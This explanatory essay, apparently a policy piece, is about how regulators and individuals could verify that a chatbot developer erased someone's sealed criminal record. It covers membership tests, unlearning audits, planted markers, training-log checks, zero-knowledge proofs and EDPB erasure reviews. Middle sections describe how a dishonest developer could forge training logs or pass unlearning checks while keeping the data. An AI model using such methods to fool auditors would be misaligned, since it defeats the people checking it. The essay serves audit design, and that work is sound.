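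$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{text in training data})}{p(s \mid \text{text not in training data})}.$$

Here $s$ is the score that the model under test gives the text. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the developer trained the model on that text.

This is hard to do for a leading chatbot. The comparison models should resemble the one under test, and nobody will repeat an enormous training run dozens of times to check one crime report. A page that appeared once among billions may have left almost no trace. Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which many methods were unreliable at identifying memorised data and small changes to the prompts affected the result. Some chatbots also don't provide the probabilities the test needs.

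A weak test is of little use in a dispute over one page. Suppose it flags 60% of the pages a model trained on and 45% of the pages it didn't. If the auditor initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had trained on the page, a positive result would raise that only to 57%. A negative result wouldn't show that the developer had deleted anything.

### Did the unlearning method work?

The most direct way to check unlearning is to compare the model's answers with those of a model retrained without the data, as researchers do with small models. But a developer that had already retrained its largest model without the twelve pages could release that model instead.

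It is more realistic to test the method on a smaller scale. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, designed an audit that works like a guessing game:

1. The auditor sets aside some batches of data and secretly chooses about half of them at random.
2. The developer's procedure trains a model on the chosen batches, along with the rest of the data, and then unlearns them. The model never sees the other half.
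3. The auditor examines the finished model and guesses which batches it once trained on, skipping any that are too uncertain.
4. The auditor repeats this over many runs. If unlearning is perfect, about half the guesses will be right.

If the auditor does reliably better, the score gives a minimum value for $\varepsilon$, the number that limits how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. Methods with a mathematical guarantee produced very small minimum values. Methods without one, including gradient ascent, often produced minimum values above 50 or 60. Even a value of 10 is too high to limit the difference effectively.

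The audit can show that a method is bad, but a low minimum doesn't prove that the method is good, because a cleverer auditor might guess better. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tested fairly small models on a standard collection of labelled pictures and on text by Shakespeare. Still, a developer that uses gradient ascent to remove people's records should have to explain why its version would do better.

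Another approach is to plant marker texts. Someone adds distinctive examples to the data before training, later asks the developer to unlearn them, and checks whether the model still responds to them. Ms R. can't do this, because the developer has already trained on her pages. A regulator could put up web pages about invented people with invented convictions, wait for a developer to collect them, and then request their removal. The developer might never collect the pages, or the model might not memorise them, so before requesting removal the regulator would have to confirm that the model could reproduce the invented facts. The test would show how the developer handles removal requests in general, but not whether it handled Ms R.'s properly.

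All these tests depend on the developer being reasonably honest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) that a dishonest developer could pass checks based on planted markers and checks that replay its logs while retaining information from the data. In experiments on image classifiers, Zhou, Zhu and Liu found in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) that a model's outputs can pass such tests even when nothing inside the model has been unlearned.

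### Why the weights can't prove removal

Even complete access to the weights would not settle the matter, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed. Training usually works on small batches of examples. At each step, the developer's software calculates how every example in the batch would change the weights $w_t$, and applies the average:

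$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla \ell(x_i; w_t).$$

Here $b$ is the number of examples in the batch, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\nabla \ell(x_i; w_t)$ is the change that example $x_i$ contributes. Different batches can have the same average change, just as 2 and 8 have the same average as 4 and 6. A batch with one of Ms R.'s pages could therefore produce the same updated weights as a batch without it.

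If that is possible at every step that used her pages, the same finished model could have come from data with or without them, and nobody could tell which from its weights. Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a castle built from friends' Lego bricks. If two friends own identical bricks, nobody can tell whose brick is in the castle. They conclude that a developer can only offer evidence about the procedure it followed, and that outsiders must be able to audit that procedure.

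An auditor could check a log of the procedure, but Thudi and colleagues argue that a developer could forge it. The log contains saved copies of the model and the batches used between them, so the auditor can repeat a step and see whether it leads to the next copy. The developer already has the genuine log from the original training run, so it would need to replace only the batches that contained the pages.

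Later researchers have disputed how serious this is in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) reports an argument by Baluta and others that an auditor should accept no discrepancy at all, because the same calculation on the same equipment gives the same result. Existing forgeries are never exact, so they would all fail this test. Suliman and colleagues consider the test too strict when the auditor has different hardware, because computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the total. They measured the discrepancies that arise without forgery and found that the errors in forged logs were often several orders of magnitude larger, which makes existing forgeries easy to detect. *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also supports the view that forgeries are detectable.

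These replies make logs more credible, but the basic point about weights still holds. They deal with forged logs and do not cover every kind of evasion that Zhang and colleagues describe.

Keeping a log is affordable for a large company. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies take up 200 terabytes. Checking the log is harder, because repeating every step takes as much computation as training the model again. Random spot checks could easily miss one person's data. If the twelve pages appeared in twelve of a million steps, an auditor who repeated 300 random steps would have about a 0.4% chance of picking one of them. The auditor would also need the original log to find the steps that used the pages and examine what the developer put in their place.

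### Cryptographic proofs

A developer may not want to show an auditor its training data or its weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For retraining, the procedure would be roughly this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its training data, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the contents without showing them.
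2. It proves that the twelve pages are not in those data.
3. It proves that it calculated each training step correctly from the data.
4. It publishes a fingerprint of the finished model, so that others can check that this is the model it puts into use.

Zhang and colleagues describe an early system of this kind by Eisenhofer and others, and another by Weng and others that relies on secure hardware to verify the calculation. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known ways of forging batches. *ZK-APEX* (2025) extends such proofs to approximate unlearning of a personalised model.

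The main obstacle is cost. A finished proof can be quick to check, but producing one takes far more computation than the training step it covers, and training a leading model is already extremely expensive. Secure hardware is cheaper, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer. Proofs seem more practical for a small model, or for a short final stage of training, than for the stage in which a large chatbot was trained on the twelve pages.

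A perfect proof would also cover only the listed pages. It wouldn't show that the developer had left out a thirteenth report, or that its chatbot could no longer find the conviction by searching the web.

### Testing for a secret

To test whether a chatbot reveals Ms R.'s conviction, an auditor has to know that she has one. An audit of 3,000 people with sealed records would need a list of their names, which Virginia avoids publishing. The auditor's questions could also end up in the developer's logs, and if one mentioned shoplifting, the company would have information it was not supposed to have.

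Ms R. can run the test herself without telling an auditor anything. But 20 answers that reveal nothing would only put the disclosure rate below about 14%, and she may not think of the wording a landlord would use. She should use a fresh account, since a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might treat her differently from a stranger. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that people who can only question a model may wrongly conclude that it doesn't hold their data. Self-testing also helps only people who know their record is sealed and have time to investigate.

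The state agency that holds the sealed records, or an independent tester under its supervision, could run a better check. It could test a copy of the whole system, including its filters and search tool, on computers where the developer can't read the questions, and publish only the totals. Virginia's exception for research might cover such a test, though it would be safer for legislators to permit it explicitly. The tester would still hold a sensitive list of names, so it should use only a sample and delete the names afterwards.

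A tester that has to use the public chatbot can hide each name among many others chosen at random and ask the same general questions about everyone. The questions shouldn't be about particular offences. This conceals who has a record but takes many more questions.

Legal clinics that help people clear their records could also recruit volunteers. That solves the problem of consent, but people who seek legal help may differ from those whose records the state sealed automatically. Clinic clients might, for instance, have worked harder to get old articles taken down.

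A general rule against reporting old, minor convictions is much easier to audit than a filter that protects only listed people. The auditor can ask the chatbot about randomly chosen private individuals and count every such conviction it mentions, true or invented, without knowing whose records are sealed. This wouldn't work for the filter, because a random sample would contain few of the listed people.

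### What regulators check now

The largest recent review of erasure in Europe relied mainly on questionnaires. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (adopted 10 February 2026) reports on a joint exercise by 32 data protection authorities. They contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 answers, more than half from the public sector. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 only gathered facts.

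Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Seventeen found organisations whose procedures for handling erasure requests were missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed. Half were concerned about back-ups, which many organisations excluded from erasure by default. Some organisations said they made data anonymous instead of deleting it, but had only masked part of the information or replaced names with codes.

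The EDPB says that an organisation that can't edit a back-up should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the old data. A developer that goes back to an earlier copy of its model would need to do the same. The EDPB also tells organisations to verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and it praises systems that automatically record each deletion. For a trained model, such a record would be evidence that the data had been erased from the training files, but not that it had been removed from the weights.

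The report doesn't discuss erasure from AI models. It mentions chatbots only as tools that some authorities offer to explain people's rights.

The answers also come from the organisations themselves, which limits what they can establish. Some authorities checked the answers against internal documents, but others did not, and a few let organisations reply anonymously. According to the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026), Bulgaria's authority received 23 anonymous replies, 14 of them from organisations that had received no erasure requests in three years. It rated compliance as "high", although it also found that many respondents lacked an adequate procedure.

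Individual complaints lead to closer scrutiny. The EDPB's register contains more than 500 final decisions in cross-border cases about erasure. Finland's data protection authority fined a parking company €75,000, partly because it had kept personal data for too long, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. In a case like that, an investigator can look for the entry in a database. If Ms R. lived in France and complained about a chatbot, the investigator would have to query the chatbot, as the CNIL already advises developers to do, and ask for the training data and logs.

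The EDPB's report describes a good practice in which some organisations send their own staff fake erasure requests to see whether they follow the procedure. A regulator could usefully test an AI developer the same way, by sending it fake erasure requests for the invented people on the regulator's own pages and then asking the chatbot what crimes those people had committed.
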